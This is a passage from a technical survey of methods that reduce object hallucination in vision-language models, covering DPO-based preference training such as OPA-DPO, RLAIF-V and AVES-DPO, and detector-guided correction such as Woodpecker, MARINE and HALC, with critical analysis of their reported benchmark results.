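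EFUF, a 2024 forerunner of Obliviate, provides the clearest test of what the penalty adds. It uses CLIP instead of annotations to decide which objects are hallucinated. On MiniGPT-4, supervised training on the model's own more accurate answers lowered CHAIR-s only from 45.9% to 44.1%, and CHAIR-i got worse. When Xing and colleagues instead penalized phrases with hallucinated objects and rewarded those with real ones, CHAIR-s fell to 36.1%, but many sentences were fragments. Combining the two methods produced fluent text with a CHAIR-s of 38.9%. Unlike preference fine-tuning, which trains on pairs of answers, neither method links a particular error to its correction.

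## Preference fine-tuning and on-policy corrections

Preference fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question about the same image, one more faithful than the other. Most work on LVLMs uses DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) developed for text-only models. The results depend heavily on where the two answers come from. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, some sets of pairs barely reduce hallucination, while others cut it by more than two-thirds.

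### From rewards to the DPO loss

DPO simplifies an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method first trains a reward model r(x, y), which scores an answer y to an input x (here an image and a question). It then trains the main model to earn high rewards without moving too far from a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference model:

maximize: average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

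Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the reference model's probability for the same answer. The KL divergence measures how far the two models differ, by averaging log(π / π_ref) over the answers that the model in training gives. β sets how strongly training penalizes this difference.

This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

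The best model is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1, but computing it would mean adding up every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues avoided this by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

They then used the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which a judge prefers answer y_w to answer y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). Both answers have the same Z(x), so it cancels. The loss is the negative logarithm of what remains:

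DPO loss = −log σ(β × log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β × log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

In the earlier example, the reference model gives "bench" 38% and "chair" 62%. Before training, π equals π_ref, so the difference inside σ is zero and the loss is 0.693. If training raises "bench" to 60% and lowers "chair" to 40%, the difference with β = 0.1 is 0.1 × (0.457 + 0.438) = 0.09, and the loss falls to 0.649. Each training step pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, with a strength that starts at 0.5β and shrinks as the difference grows. The loss depends only on this difference, so it can also fall while the preferred answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster.

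### Three ways to make the pairs

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, sort existing methods by where the two answers in each preference pair come from. They call an answer on-policy if the reference model would produce it with appreciable probability, and off-policy if it almost never would.

One way to build preference pairs is to inject errors into correct answers. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called POVID. It uses 17,000 answers from LLaVA's instruction data as the preferred answers and has GPT-4V add plausible mistakes to create the rejected ones. In a caption about two men in a small boat, for example, GPT-4V added fishing poles that were not in the image. A second training stage adds noise to the image and has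 the LVLM predict each next word of the correct answer. These predictions form another rejected answer. The HALVA method also injects errors into correct answers.

Yang and colleagues object that a model gains little from learning to avoid mistakes it would not have made. When they retested POVID on Object HalBench, LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-s fell only from 55.67% to 50.67%, whereas Zhou and colleagues had reported a drop from 66.8% to 31.8%. But the objection doesn't apply to POVID's second stage, which uses noise to draw errors from the LVLM itself. If the objection were right, this stage should help more than training on errors invented by GPT-4V. In Zhou and colleagues' tests it helped less, lowering CHAIR-s only to 50.4% on its own, while GPT-4V's errors alone lowered it to 39.6%.

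Another way is to have an expert correct the model's answers. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, had people correct about 1,400 answers from Muffin, an open LVLM. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 changed segments, and 41% of the changes concerned objects. Since the rest of each answer stays the same, RLHF-V gives the changed tokens more weight when it computes the answer's log-probability:

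log π(y | x) = (1/N) × (Σ log p(unchanged tokens) + γ × Σ log p(changed tokens)), with γ > 1

N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of changed ones, so longer answers don't score higher. Human judges found invented objects in 33.6% of Muffin's answers and 21.9% of RLHF-V's, a relative drop of 34.8%. Some of that drop may come from two other changes Yu, Yao and colleagues made. They fine-tuned the model on human-labelled questions about images, and they stopped cropping training images at random, because a crop can remove an object that the caption mentions. HA-DPO takes the same approach but uses GPT-4 to make the corrections, though its reported results conflict.

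The last way is to let the model write both answers. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled several answers to each question and had a language model split them into single claims, such as "The clock reads around 11:20". An open LVLM then answered a yes/no question about each claim. In each pair, the preferred answer was the one with fewer claims for which "no" was more probable than "yes". They also dropped pairs with very short preferred answers, so that the two sides differed in length by less than a word on average. They ran the method for four rounds of 4,000 instructions, with new answers from the updated model in each round.

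Human evaluators agreed with 96.7% of the preference pairs made by splitting answers into claims, but with only 66.7% when the same kind of LVLM graded whole answers. Yu, Zhang and colleagues report that RLAIF-V lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-s from 54.5% to 10.5%, with the larger LLaVA-NeXT-34B as the judge. The score of the 12-billion-parameter OmniLMM, which judged its own answers, fell from 19.4% to 4.5%. However, both answers in a pair may contain the same hallucination, such as a handbag that isn't in the image, and the pair then gives no training signal against it.

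### Whether DPO can teach an unfamiliar answer

Expert corrections avoid shared errors, but Yang and colleagues argue that DPO cannot learn from them properly. In DPO's exact solution, an answer's trained probability is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward, so an answer with zero reference probability stays at zero whatever its reward. They also show that the KL divergence becomes infinite if the reference probability approaches zero while the trained model's probability stays above zero. They conclude that DPO can never teach a strictly off-policy answer.

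The proof holds only in that limit, which real models don't reach because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. Suppose the reference model gives a corrected answer a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Raising that to 1% adds about 0.4 to the KL divergence, a penalty of 0.04 units of reward at β = 0.1. Raising it to 50% adds about 22, a large but finite penalty of 2.2.

The definition of "on-policy" is also hard to apply to long answers. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 50%, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, even if the model wrote it. Average probability per token is a more useful measure, and Yang and colleagues use it in their experiments.

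The argument about training steps is more persuasive. Suppose DPO raises the probability of the corrected answer from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰ and leaves that of the rejected one unchanged. At β = 0.1, the factor that scales the pair's updates falls from 0.5 to 0.09, as if the pair were nearly learned, although the model still has almost no chance of producing the corrected answer. So DPO slows down early on unfamiliar answers, but experiments are needed to show how much this matters.

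### The four steps of OPA-DPO

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to make the expert's corrections familiar before DPO begins. Their method, On-Policy Alignment DPO (OPA-DPO), has four steps:

1. The LVLM answers questions about the training images, with sampling.
2. GPT-4V compares each answer with the image and a reference answer. It grades every sentence from 1 to 4, labels errors as failures of image recognition or of language comprehension, and rewrites wrong sentences with as few changes as possible.
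3. The LVLM trains on the reference answers and the corrected answers with the ordinary supervised loss. This is the on-policy alignment step. It uses LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.
4. DPO starts from the resulting model and also uses it as the reference model.

Rafailov and colleagues had already recommended something similar. They advised developers who don't have the model that produced the preference data to first train the reference model on the preferred answers.

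The final step uses a loss with three terms. Let Δ(y, m) stand for β × log(π(y | x, m) / π_OPA(y | x, m)), where x is now the question alone, m is the image and π_OPA is the model from step 3. For each preferred answer y, which is either the reference answer or the corrected one, the terms are:

- language correction = −log σ(Δ(y, m) − Δ(original answer, m))
- image focus = −log σ(Δ(y, m) − Δ(y, masked image))
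- anchor = −log σ(Δ(y, m))
- total loss = language correction + 0.2 × image focus + 1.0 × anchor

Language correction uses the usual DPO comparison between the corrected answer and the original, but weights each sentence in both. Yang and colleagues say the weights focus training on the wrong sentences and their corrections, but their published values do the reverse, giving 2.5 to a fully correct sentence and 1.0 to a completely wrong one. Dropping the sentence weights, including those in the image-focus term, raised the hallucination rate (Hal) on AMBER only from 11.6% to 12.6%.

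The image-focus term compares the same answer given the real image and given a copy with 30% of the pixels masked, which rewards the model for relying on visual evidence. Without this term, LLaVA-1.5-7B got stuck repeating itself in 15.7% of AMBER descriptions, compared with 0.6% for the full method. Raising the term's coefficient from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered Hal to 9.3% but caused repetition in 20.8% of descriptions and reduced object coverage (Cover) to 43.5%.

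DPO's loss does not depend on absolute probabilities, so the anchor penalizes any fall in the probability of a good answer. Without the anchor, repetition rose to 6.7% and Cover dropped by about two points.

### Results with 4,800 samples

Yang and colleagues used greedy decoding for their own measurements, so the gains don't come from replacing a weak sampling baseline. The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

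| Model | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover | Object HalBench CHAIR-s | MMHal-Bench grade (out of 6) | POPE adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.67% | 2.01 | 84.93% |
| RLAIF-V, 16,000 samples | 16.2% | 50.4% | 16.00% | 3.00 | 81.57% |
| Supervised step only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 28.00% | 2.41 | 82.53% |
| DPO without the supervised step | 22.6% | 48.0% | 23.00% | – | – |
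| OPA-DPO, 4,800 samples | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.00% | 2.83 | 82.60% |

OPA-DPO cut both hallucination rates by at least two-thirds while naming somewhat fewer real objects. On POPE, precision rose from 89.10% to 95.61%. Together with the accuracy figures, this implies that the model wrongly confirmed absent objects less often (about 3% of the time, down from 10%) but also correctly confirmed present ones less often (about 68%, down from 80%). The supervised step alone produced nearly the same scores, so it seems to cause the shift towards answering "no". The overall score on LLaVA-Bench hardly changed (83.0 to 83.2).

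The published examples show the kind of detail that OPA-DPO loses. The unmodified 13B model described three walkers as having backpacks when they had none. After OPA-DPO training, it no longer mentioned backpacks, but it also left out the trees. In another picture, a young man sits on concrete steps looking at his phone, and the OPA-DPO description omits the phone. Yang and colleagues say the missing details are often not central, but the phone seems central to that picture. OPA-DPO improved answers to questions with a false premise, such as a request to describe a girl's outfit in a picture of a basketball. Ordinary DPO generally left the model's absurd answers to such questions unchanged, while OPA-DPO taught it to point out the mistake.

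RLAIF-V hallucinated more often than OPA-DPO but kept more detail and had a better score on MMHal-Bench. The difference in sample size also makes OPA-DPO look more data-efficient than it is. Its 4,800 samples come from RLAIF-V's dataset, and its reference answers are the ones RLAIF-V had already selected as preferred, so OPA-DPO benefits from RLAIF-V's filtering as well as GPT-4V's corrections.

### Testing the on-policy explanation

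Yang and colleagues measured how far training moved the model on 200 answers that GPT-4V had revised heavily. After ordinary DPO, the average KL divergence per token from the unmodified 7B model was 0.039. After OPA-DPO it was 0.371, and after the supervised step alone it was 0.276. They take this as evidence that DPO alone cannot bring the model close to off-policy answers.

The figures confirm that DPO moves the model very little, but not that unfamiliar answers are the reason. DPO moved the aligned model even less, by 0.025, although the corrections were already familiar to it. The supervised step also began with a learning rate 20 times higher than DPO's, which by itself would produce larger changes.

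The ablation is better evidence. With the same data, adding the supervised step before DPO cut Hal from 22.6% to 11.6% and left Cover almost unchanged (48.0% and 47.9%), so fewer mentions of real objects can't explain the improvement. But DPO without the step had already lowered Hal by 12 points and CHAIR-s by more than 32, so the model clearly learned something from off-policy corrections. Part of that gain may come from the rejected answers, which the model wrote itself and which DPO makes less probable.

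A stricter test is whether the two stages together reduce hallucination more than their separate effects would predict. If each stage reduced hallucination by the same proportion with or without the other, the 7B model would reach a Hal of 15.1% and a CHAIR-s of 11.6%. The measured values were 11.6% and 13.00%, so Hal was better than predicted and CHAIR-s was worse. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the same calculation gives 18.5% and 20.1%, and the measured values were clearly better on both, at 12.8% and 16.33%. The larger model therefore provides stronger evidence that the supervised step makes DPO more effective.

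### Pairs chosen by a classifier

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, returned to self-generated pairs and tried to remove their main weakness, hallucinations in the preferred answer. They trained Qwen2-VL-7B as a classifier that estimates the probability that an LVLM's answer contains a hallucination, given the image, the question and a correct answer. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, labelled 8,400 answers for the training data using COCO's object lists.

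For each question, the LVLM writes five answers. The one with the lowest hallucination probability becomes the preferred answer and the one with the highest becomes the rejected answer. If all five probabilities fall on the same side of 50%, the question is dropped. DPO then gives more weight to pairs that the model can't yet tell apart and less to pairs it separates easily or gets badly wrong, since the badly wrong ones may be mislabelled.

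On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the method lowered CHAIR-s from 55.00% to 12.33% and Hal from 34.7% to 13.6%, with Cover at 48.6%. The MMHal-Bench grade rose from 2.01 to 3.01, and accuracy on the English version of MMBench, a test of general ability, rose by about a point. The first round of training used reference answers as the preferred ones, so the method isn't purely on-policy. But that round lowered CHAIR-s only to 48.67%, and most of the gain came from the second, on-policy round. Filtering the questions was also important, as CHAIR-s was 19.00% without it, compared with 13.67% for the filtered version with ordinary DPO weights.

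Yu, Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that the most probable hallucinated word remains the most probable word after off-policy training, but the proof leaves out the word that training is meant to promote. Suppose a model gives "chair" 50%, "bench" 30% and "stool" 20%, and the correct word in the training answer is "bench". One gradient step of size 1 on the logits changes the probabilities to 28% for "chair", 56% for "bench" and 15% for "stool". "Chair" is still more probable than "stool", consistent with the proof, but "bench" is now more probable than both. The proof also concludes that the gap between "chair" and "stool" cannot shrink, but here it falls from 30 percentage points to 13. The last step of the derivation has a sign error. The case for on-policy data therefore depends on the experiments.

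### AVES-DPO: self-corrected answers

Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, keep corrections on-policy by having the LVLM rewrite its own answers. Their method, AVES-DPO, first lists the objects, attributes and relations in the LVLM's description. Two object detectors, YOLO-World and Grounding DINO, check each object. Two large Qwen3-VL models settle disagreements between the detectors and check the attributes and relations. The LVLM then removes or replaces the errors in its description and adds missing details. The new text goes through the same checks up to three times for the 7B model, and the researchers discard it if it never passes.

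The LVLM supplies the wording, but the judgments about the image come from the detectors and Qwen models, even though Lim and colleagues list the source of feedback as "self". As with CHAIR-DPO, these outside models are needed only during training.

Self-corrected text appears to be closer to the model's usual output than text corrected by GPT-4V. In a comparison of 200 corrected answers with the originals, the LVLM's own corrections had about the same average log-probability per token as the originals, while GPT-4V's corrections scored well below them.

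With 5,200 pairs, AVES-DPO lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-s from 51.4% to 12.2% and its Hal from 32.5% to 12.6%. It also raised accuracy on AMBER's relation questions from 58.5% to 66.6%. But Cover fell from 50.5% to 40.8%, a much larger loss of detail than with OPA-DPO or the classifier method. Training on more pairs lowered Cover along with Hal. Hal was 23.2% and Cover 48.3% with 600 pairs, compared with 10.1% and 37.8% with 10,900. OPA-DPO's supervised step alone matched the 600-pair Hal of 23.2% with a higher Cover of 52.8%, though its baseline Cover was only about one point above AVES-DPO's.

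The effect on general ability depended on model size. The 7B model's total on MME's perception tasks rose from 1,456 to 1,491, but the 13B model's total fell from 1,528 to 1,364, and its score for reading text in images dropped from 132.5 to 72.5 out of 200. Lim and colleagues suggest that the larger model became too cautious to use its background knowledge.

### Familiar answers or matching style

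Four of these studies use LLaVA-1.5-7B to compare on-policy training with a less on-policy alternative. The figures are CHAIR-s scores on Object HalBench. Test settings differ between studies, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Study | Less on-policy version | More on-policy version |
|---|---|---|
| Yu, Zhang and colleagues | Human-written preferred answers: 25.7% | Model's own preferred answers: 10.1% |
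| Yang and colleagues | No supervised step before DPO: 23.00% | With the supervised step: 13.00% |
| Yu, Xu and colleagues | Reference answers as preferred: 24.33% | Model's own preferred answers: 13.67% |
| Lim and colleagues | Corrections by GPT-4V: 38.4% | Corrections by the model itself: 12.2% |

The effect has the same direction in every comparison, so the practical advice is fairly safe. The comparison by Lim and colleagues is the least certain, because they don't report Cover for the model trained on GPT-4V's corrections, and some of that model's higher hallucination rate could come from naming more objects.

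The reason for the advantage is less clear. Yu, Zhang and colleagues attribute it to style. When one model writes both answers under the same conditions, the answers differ mainly in how faithful they are. A human-written answer also differs from a model-written one in wording and structure, and DPO may learn those differences instead. In support of this explanation, a model can also learn from pairs it didn't write. Pairs that OmniLMM wrote and judged reduced hallucination in LLaVA-1.5 and two smaller MiniCPM-V models, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM itself.

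Each human correction in RLHF-V's preference pairs keeps most of the original wording, so the two answers match closely in style. Yet when Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on these pairs, CHAIR-s was 28.5%, far worse than the 10.1% from training on LLaVA's own answers to the same instructions. They found that the original answers in RLHF-V came from a small set of other models, whose hallucinations had little in common with LLaVA's. Matching style is evidently not enough if the rejected answers contain errors that the model being trained seldom makes.

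## Object detectors that correct or guide the model: Woodpecker and MARINE

CHAIR-DPO and AVES-DPO run object detectors only while they build training data, but a detector can also examine the image for every new answer. *Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) uses a detector to correct the answer after the LVLM has written it. *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Image-Grounded Guidance* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents MARINE, which guides the LVLM during generation by giving it a list of detected objects. Because the LVLM still writes the final answer in MARINE, that answer can contradict the detector's results, whereas Woodpecker can use those results to change what the LVLM wrote.

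### Woodpecker on one caption

Woodpecker combines several ready-made models. The main ones are GPT-3.5, which handles text only, the detector Grounding DINO, which searches an image for any phrase, and BLIP-2, which answers short questions about the image. In one published example, an LVLM describes an elephant on a dirt ground with "a blue bag and a tire nearby". The picture actually shows two tires. The paper prints only the caption before and after correction, but the prompts indicate what each stage should produce:

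1. **Key concept extraction.** GPT-3.5 lists the concrete objects in the caption: elephant, bag, tire.
2. **Question formulation.** A fixed template asks whether each object is present and how many there are. GPT-3.5 adds questions about attributes, such as what colour the bag is and what the elephant is doing.
3. **Visual knowledge validation.** Grounding DINO draws a box around every match, which gives one elephant, one bag and two tires. BLIP-2 answers the attribute questions.
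4. **Visual claim generation.** A template turns the counts into statements, such as that there are two tires. Another model turns each attribute question and its answer into a statement, such as that the bag is blue.
5. **Hallucination correction.** GPT-3.5 receives the statements and the original caption, corrects the caption with as few changes as possible, and adds the coordinates of each box after the object's name.

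The new caption mentions two tires. GPT-4V, acting as judge, graded it 10 out of 10 for accuracy and 9 for detail, up from 8 and 6 for the original caption. Its explanation attributed the higher detail grade to the box coordinates, which most readers would not count as richer description. The same effect probably inflates Woodpecker's wider results. In a test with ten description requests, LLaVA's average grade rose from 7.1 to 7.8 for accuracy but from 7.1 to 8.6 for detail, and Yin and colleagues attribute the gain in detail to the boxes.

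### Whose answers does Woodpecker give?

For yes/no questions, Woodpecker turns the LVLM's answer into a full statement, then corrects the statement. Yin and colleagues tested this on a small version of POPE, with 50 images and 300 questions per setting, and on MME's four hallucination subtasks.

| LVLM | POPE random, accuracy | POPE adversarial, accuracy | MME (out of 800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 86.00% → 87.67% | 73.33% → 80.67% | 422 → 565 |
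| MiniGPT-4 | 54.67% → 85.33% | 55.00% → 82.33% | 280 → 528 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 62.00% → 86.33% | 56.33% → 81.00% | 300 → 555 |
| Otter | 72.33% → 86.67% | 66.67% → 83.00% | 448 → 572 |

Correction reduced the largest accuracy gap between the four models on random questions from 31 points to less than 3. The corrected answers evidently come mostly from Grounding DINO, whichever LVLM wrote the draft. MiniGPT-4's 31-point gain therefore reflects how weak that model was more than how well Woodpecker repairs text.

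The detector also removes correct answers. Of the 150 random questions about present objects, mPLUG-Owl answered 142 correctly, and Woodpecker reduced that to 117. But it also cut false confirmations of absent objects from 106 to 8, for a net gain of 73 correct answers in 300. LLaVA had far fewer errors to fix. Its false confirmations fell from 18 to 5, but its correct confirmations also fell, from 126 to 118, for a net gain of five. As the LVLM improves, the detector's misses cancel more of the benefit.

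Results from tests of this size may not hold on larger ones. The hallucination detector in *CutPaste&Find* (2025), which also relies on Grounding DINO and BLIP-2, scored 94.67% on adversarial questions about 50 images but only 81.26% on the full adversarial set.

To see what each component contributes, Yin and colleagues replaced the LVLM with a dummy that always answers "Yes", which is right for half of MME's questions. Adding only the detector's statements produced most of the improvement on existence and counting, while adding only BLIP-2's statements produced the improvement on colour. The full system did best, with 79.2% of the answers right after correction. The rest were either errors that Woodpecker missed or right answers that it changed to wrong ones.

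Neither component helps much with position. The LVLMs gained between 2 and 20 points out of 200 on the position subtask, compared with 47 to 78 on colour. Yin and colleagues suggest that BLIP-2 is weak at spatial questions and that GPT-3.5 is poor at inferring positions from box coordinates.

### LURE's trained reviser

LURE, the method in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, also corrects finished text, but it uses a second LVLM trained as a reviser instead of a detector. To make the training data, GPT-3.5 takes correct captions and adds objects that would plausibly appear in the same scene. A placeholder then replaces objects that the original LVLM was unsure about or that come late in the text. The reviser learns to recover the correct caption from the image and the damaged text. In use, the same kind of placeholder hides doubtful objects before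 the reviser rewrites the caption. Zhao and colleagues hid objects that had a probability below about 41% or were in the last fifth of the text. The reviser tends to write a long description whatever the user asked for. When they requested short captions from LLaVA-1.5, LURE raised CHAIR-s from 8.8% to 38.9%. Cutting its text to the original number of sentences still left CHAIR-s at 18.4%.

### MARINE: detections as a prompt

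MARINE uses two vision models. DETR (Detection Transformer) locates objects from a fixed set of categories, and RAM++ tags an image with the names of things in it. MARINE keeps only the objects that both models find, treating synonyms as the same object, and lists them in a sentence before the user's request. If both models find a person and a bench, MARINE tells the LVLM that the image contains a person and a bench, then instructs it to use this information. Using words avoids the need to train a new connector, which DETR's internal features would require because they don't match the LVLM's embeddings.

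The LVLM then computes each token twice, once with the list and once without it. MARINE mixes the two predictions:

log p(y) = γ × log p(y | image, list, question, text so far) + (1 − γ) × log p(y | image, question, text so far)

The results are rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. At γ = 0 the list has no effect, and at γ = 1 the method is the same as adding the list to the prompt. Zhao and colleagues used γ = 0.7 in their main tests.

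In the earlier example, "a woman sitting on a", the LVLM gave "chair" a logit of 2.5 and "bench" 2.0. Suppose the logits become 1.5 and 3.0 when the list includes "bench". The mixture gives "chair" 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 2.5 = 1.8 and "bench" 0.7 × 3.0 + 0.3 × 2.0 = 2.7, so the probability of "bench" rises from 38% to 71%. The formula resembles VCD's, except that MARINE averages in a better-informed prediction instead of subtracting a worse one.

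The extra information seems to matter more than the mixing. CHAIR scores generally fell as γ rose from 0 to 1, and some models did best at 1, where there is no mixing. The case for a lower γ is that the LVLM follows instructions better. In one example, the answer at γ = 1 named more of the real objects but added details the user hadn't asked for. Zhao and colleagues recommend values between 0.3 and 0.7.

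### Results by model

The table compares greedy decoding with and without MARINE on 500 COCO images. The prompt asks for a short caption, and the limit is 64 tokens.

| LVLM | CHAIR-s | Recall | POPE adversarial, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 26.6% → 17.8% | 47.4% → 50.8% | 51.8% → 66.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 8.8% → 6.2% | 41.1% → 44.3% | 79.4% → 85.0% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 8.2% → 11.8% | 41.1% → 49.7% | 82.7% → 83.0% |
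| mPLUG-Owl2 | 6.2% → 4.2% | 38.8% → 41.4% | 72.5% → 82.8% |
| InstructBLIP | 5.0% → 2.2% | 33.2% → 36.3% | 79.8% → 81.7% |

Recall rose on all five models with MARINE, which is unusual among the methods covered so far. Woodpecker checks only what the caption already mentions, but MARINE's list can also lead the LVLM to mention an object it would have left out. On MiniGPT-v2, hallucination increased along with recall, with CHAIR-i rising from 4.2% to 4.9%.

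The POPE results depend partly on a stricter prompt, which tells the LVLM to answer only from the list. If the detectors miss an object, this prompt makes the LVLM more likely to wrongly answer "no". Judging by InstructBLIP's accuracy and share of "yes" answers, it wrongly confirmed about 7% of absent objects, down from 29%, but its correct confirmations of objects that were present fell from about 88% to 71%. Its F1 score fell from 81.4 to 79.4 even though its accuracy improved.

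### What a perfect detector would add

*Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Classifier-Free Guidance* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the MARINE paper, used DETR alone and compared DETR's list of objects with the true object labels. The figures are accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions.

| LVLM | Greedy decoding, no list | DETR's list | True list |
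|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 51.8% | 80.6% | 84.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 79.4% | 90.2% | 96.1% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 82.7% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 72.5% | 77.9% | 80.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 79.8% | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| LLaMA-Adapter-v2 | 55.7% | 66.6% | 68.6% |

Replacing DETR with a perfect detector would add only 2 to 6 points. Given a correct list of the objects in the image, the LVLM could in principle answer nearly every question by reading the list, so most of the remaining errors come from the LVLM failing to use it. Even with the correct list, InstructBLIP got 3% of the questions wrong and LLaMA-Adapter-v2 got 31% wrong.

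Detector quality made a bigger difference to captions. Replacing DETR's object list with the true one lowered LLaVA's CHAIR-s from 24.3% to 13.8% and raised its recall from 67.8% to 92.3%. Lowering DETR's confidence threshold added both real and false objects to the list, and both recall and hallucination increased.

The 2025 experiments, which used different settings, suggest that even a perfect object list does not prevent all hallucinations. With true labels, CHAIR-i was lower than with the two detectors on four of the five models, but CHAIR-s was higher on three. LLaVA still named an absent object in 19.6% of captions. The caption prompt lists the objects present but doesn't say there are no others, so the LVLM can still add some.

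Detector guidance helped LLaVA only when two detectors had to agree on an object. Its CHAIR-s was 27.6% with DETR alone and 29.0% with RAM++ alone, both worse than the 26.6% for greedy decoding without a detector. It was 17.8% when the list included only objects that both detectors found, and 30.4% when it included objects that either found. LLaVA-1.5 was less sensitive to false entries and did slightly better with the longer list (5.4%) than with the shorter one (6.2%).

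### HALC: using the detector to zoom in

In *HALC*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use a detector to decide where the LVLM should look rather than what it should write. They were motivated by a test on MME questions in which they searched by brute force for the best crop of each image. Answering from that crop removed more than 84.5% of the hallucinations on average, so the LVLM could often recognise the right object without the distracting surroundings.

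HALC acts whenever the LVLM proposes a word that could describe an object, an attribute or a relation. If the LVLM proposes "surfboard" while describing a man with a clock on a beach, Grounding DINO searches the image for a surfboard and marks the region that matches best, which may be the area around the clock. HALC takes several crops of increasing size around that region and has the LVLM predict the word from each one. It then applies VCD's formula to the pairs of crops whose predictions differ most, using the two crops in place of the clear and noisy images. HALC subtracts in both directions because either crop could be the better one. It keeps several candidate sentences, as in beam search, and ranks them with BLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image.

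HALC beat ordinary beam search, the fairest baseline, on all three models tested. CHAIR-s fell from 18.67% to 13.80% on LLaVA-1.5, from 29.56% to 17.80% on MiniGPT-4 and from 21.67% to 17.33% on mPLUG-Owl2. Chen and colleagues don't report recall. The detector contributes only part of the gain. In a separate test, CHAIR-s was 22.0% when the crops started from Grounding DINO's region, 23.9% from the centre of the image, 25.6% from a random region and 27.8% from the whole image. Choosing among the candidate sentences at random instead of with BLIP raised CHAIR-s to 26.6%.

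### Limits of the detector's vocabulary and eyesight

DETR recognises only COCO's 80 object categories, which don't include "tire", so MARINE could not have supplied the missing tire in the elephant caption. RAM++ recognises many more, but MARINE discards anything that DETR doesn't also detect. This weakness doesn't show in the captioning tests because CHAIR ignores objects outside the same 80 categories. The tests may also overstate how well DETR performs, because its developers trained the standard version on COCO's 2017 training set, which includes most of the 2014 validation images used in the first MARINE tests. MARINE raised LLaVA's POPE accuracy by 18.0 points on COCO images but 10.5 on GQA images, and mPLUG-Owl2's by 8.8 on COCO and 6.4 on GQA.

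Grounding DINO accepts any phrase, which solves the vocabulary problem, but Chen and colleagues found that it can locate an object that isn't there, such as the surfboard, especially at a low confidence threshold. Such a false match is useful in HALC, which needs only a region to examine, but in Woodpecker it would confirm the hallucination. A high threshold makes the detector miss faint or small objects instead. In one example in *CutPaste&Find*, Woodpecker wrongly reports that an image contains no sports ball.

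Object lists also omit attributes and relations. MARINE leaves these entirely to the LVLM, while Woodpecker relies on BLIP-2 and the questions GPT-3.5 generates. *CutPaste&Find* reran Woodpecker with the stronger GPT-4o and measured about 90% to 93% accuracy on POPE. On R-Bench, a set of yes/no questions about relations, Woodpecker scored only 55% on questions about whole images and 57% on those about particular objects, barely better than guessing. These models are not the only cause, since the detector in *CutPaste&Find* uses the same two vision models as Woodpecker and scored 79% and 72%. It asks BLIP-2 directly about each relation and compares the image with a library of annotated examples. Woodpecker instead prompts GPT-3.5 to prefer simple questions about a single object.

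### Errors that pass from stage to stage

Each stage of Woodpecker works only with the previous stage's output. Woodpecker prompts GPT-3.5 to skip anything worded as uncertain in the caption, so a hallucination such as "there may be a dog behind the fence" would go unchecked. Missing information can also cast doubt on a true statement. When asked whether a woman was sitting on a black leather couch, Woodpecker found the woman and the couch but replied that its information did not confirm that the couch was leather, although it was.

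False detections can add new errors to a corrected answer. When Zhao and colleagues asked whether a picture of dolls contained a book, Woodpecker correctly changed LLaVA's "yes" to "no", but described two beds where there was only one. Woodpecker makes a single pass, so it doesn't catch such mistakes, though later methods verify in several rounds.

MARINE has fewer stages, but it can pass on errors too. In one of its examples, LLaVA-1.5's description of a desk includes a cup that isn't there. MARINE removes the cup but adds a baseball glove, which GPT-4V identified as part of a teddy bear's outfit. "Baseball glove" is one of DETR's categories, so the mistake may well have come from the detector. The new description also omits the title of a law book, which the original description gave correctly.

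## Feedback from image generators and segmentation tools: DeGF and Kestrel

Woodpecker and MARINE search the image for objects. *Self-Correcting Decoding with Generative Feedback for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces DeGF (Decoding with Generative Feedback), which uses an image generator to draw what the LVLM's first answer describes. The LVLM then answers again using both the original image and the drawing. If the first answer mentions a chair that isn't in the photograph, the drawing should contain one, and the mismatch can reveal the error.

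*Kestrel* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of the same name that is closer to Woodpecker. It checks the answer with a tool that finds objects in the photograph. Unlike Woodpecker, it can repeat the check, and it keeps the original answer unless the evidence against it is strong. DeGF and Kestrel both count as external verifiers here, although their papers call them training-free.

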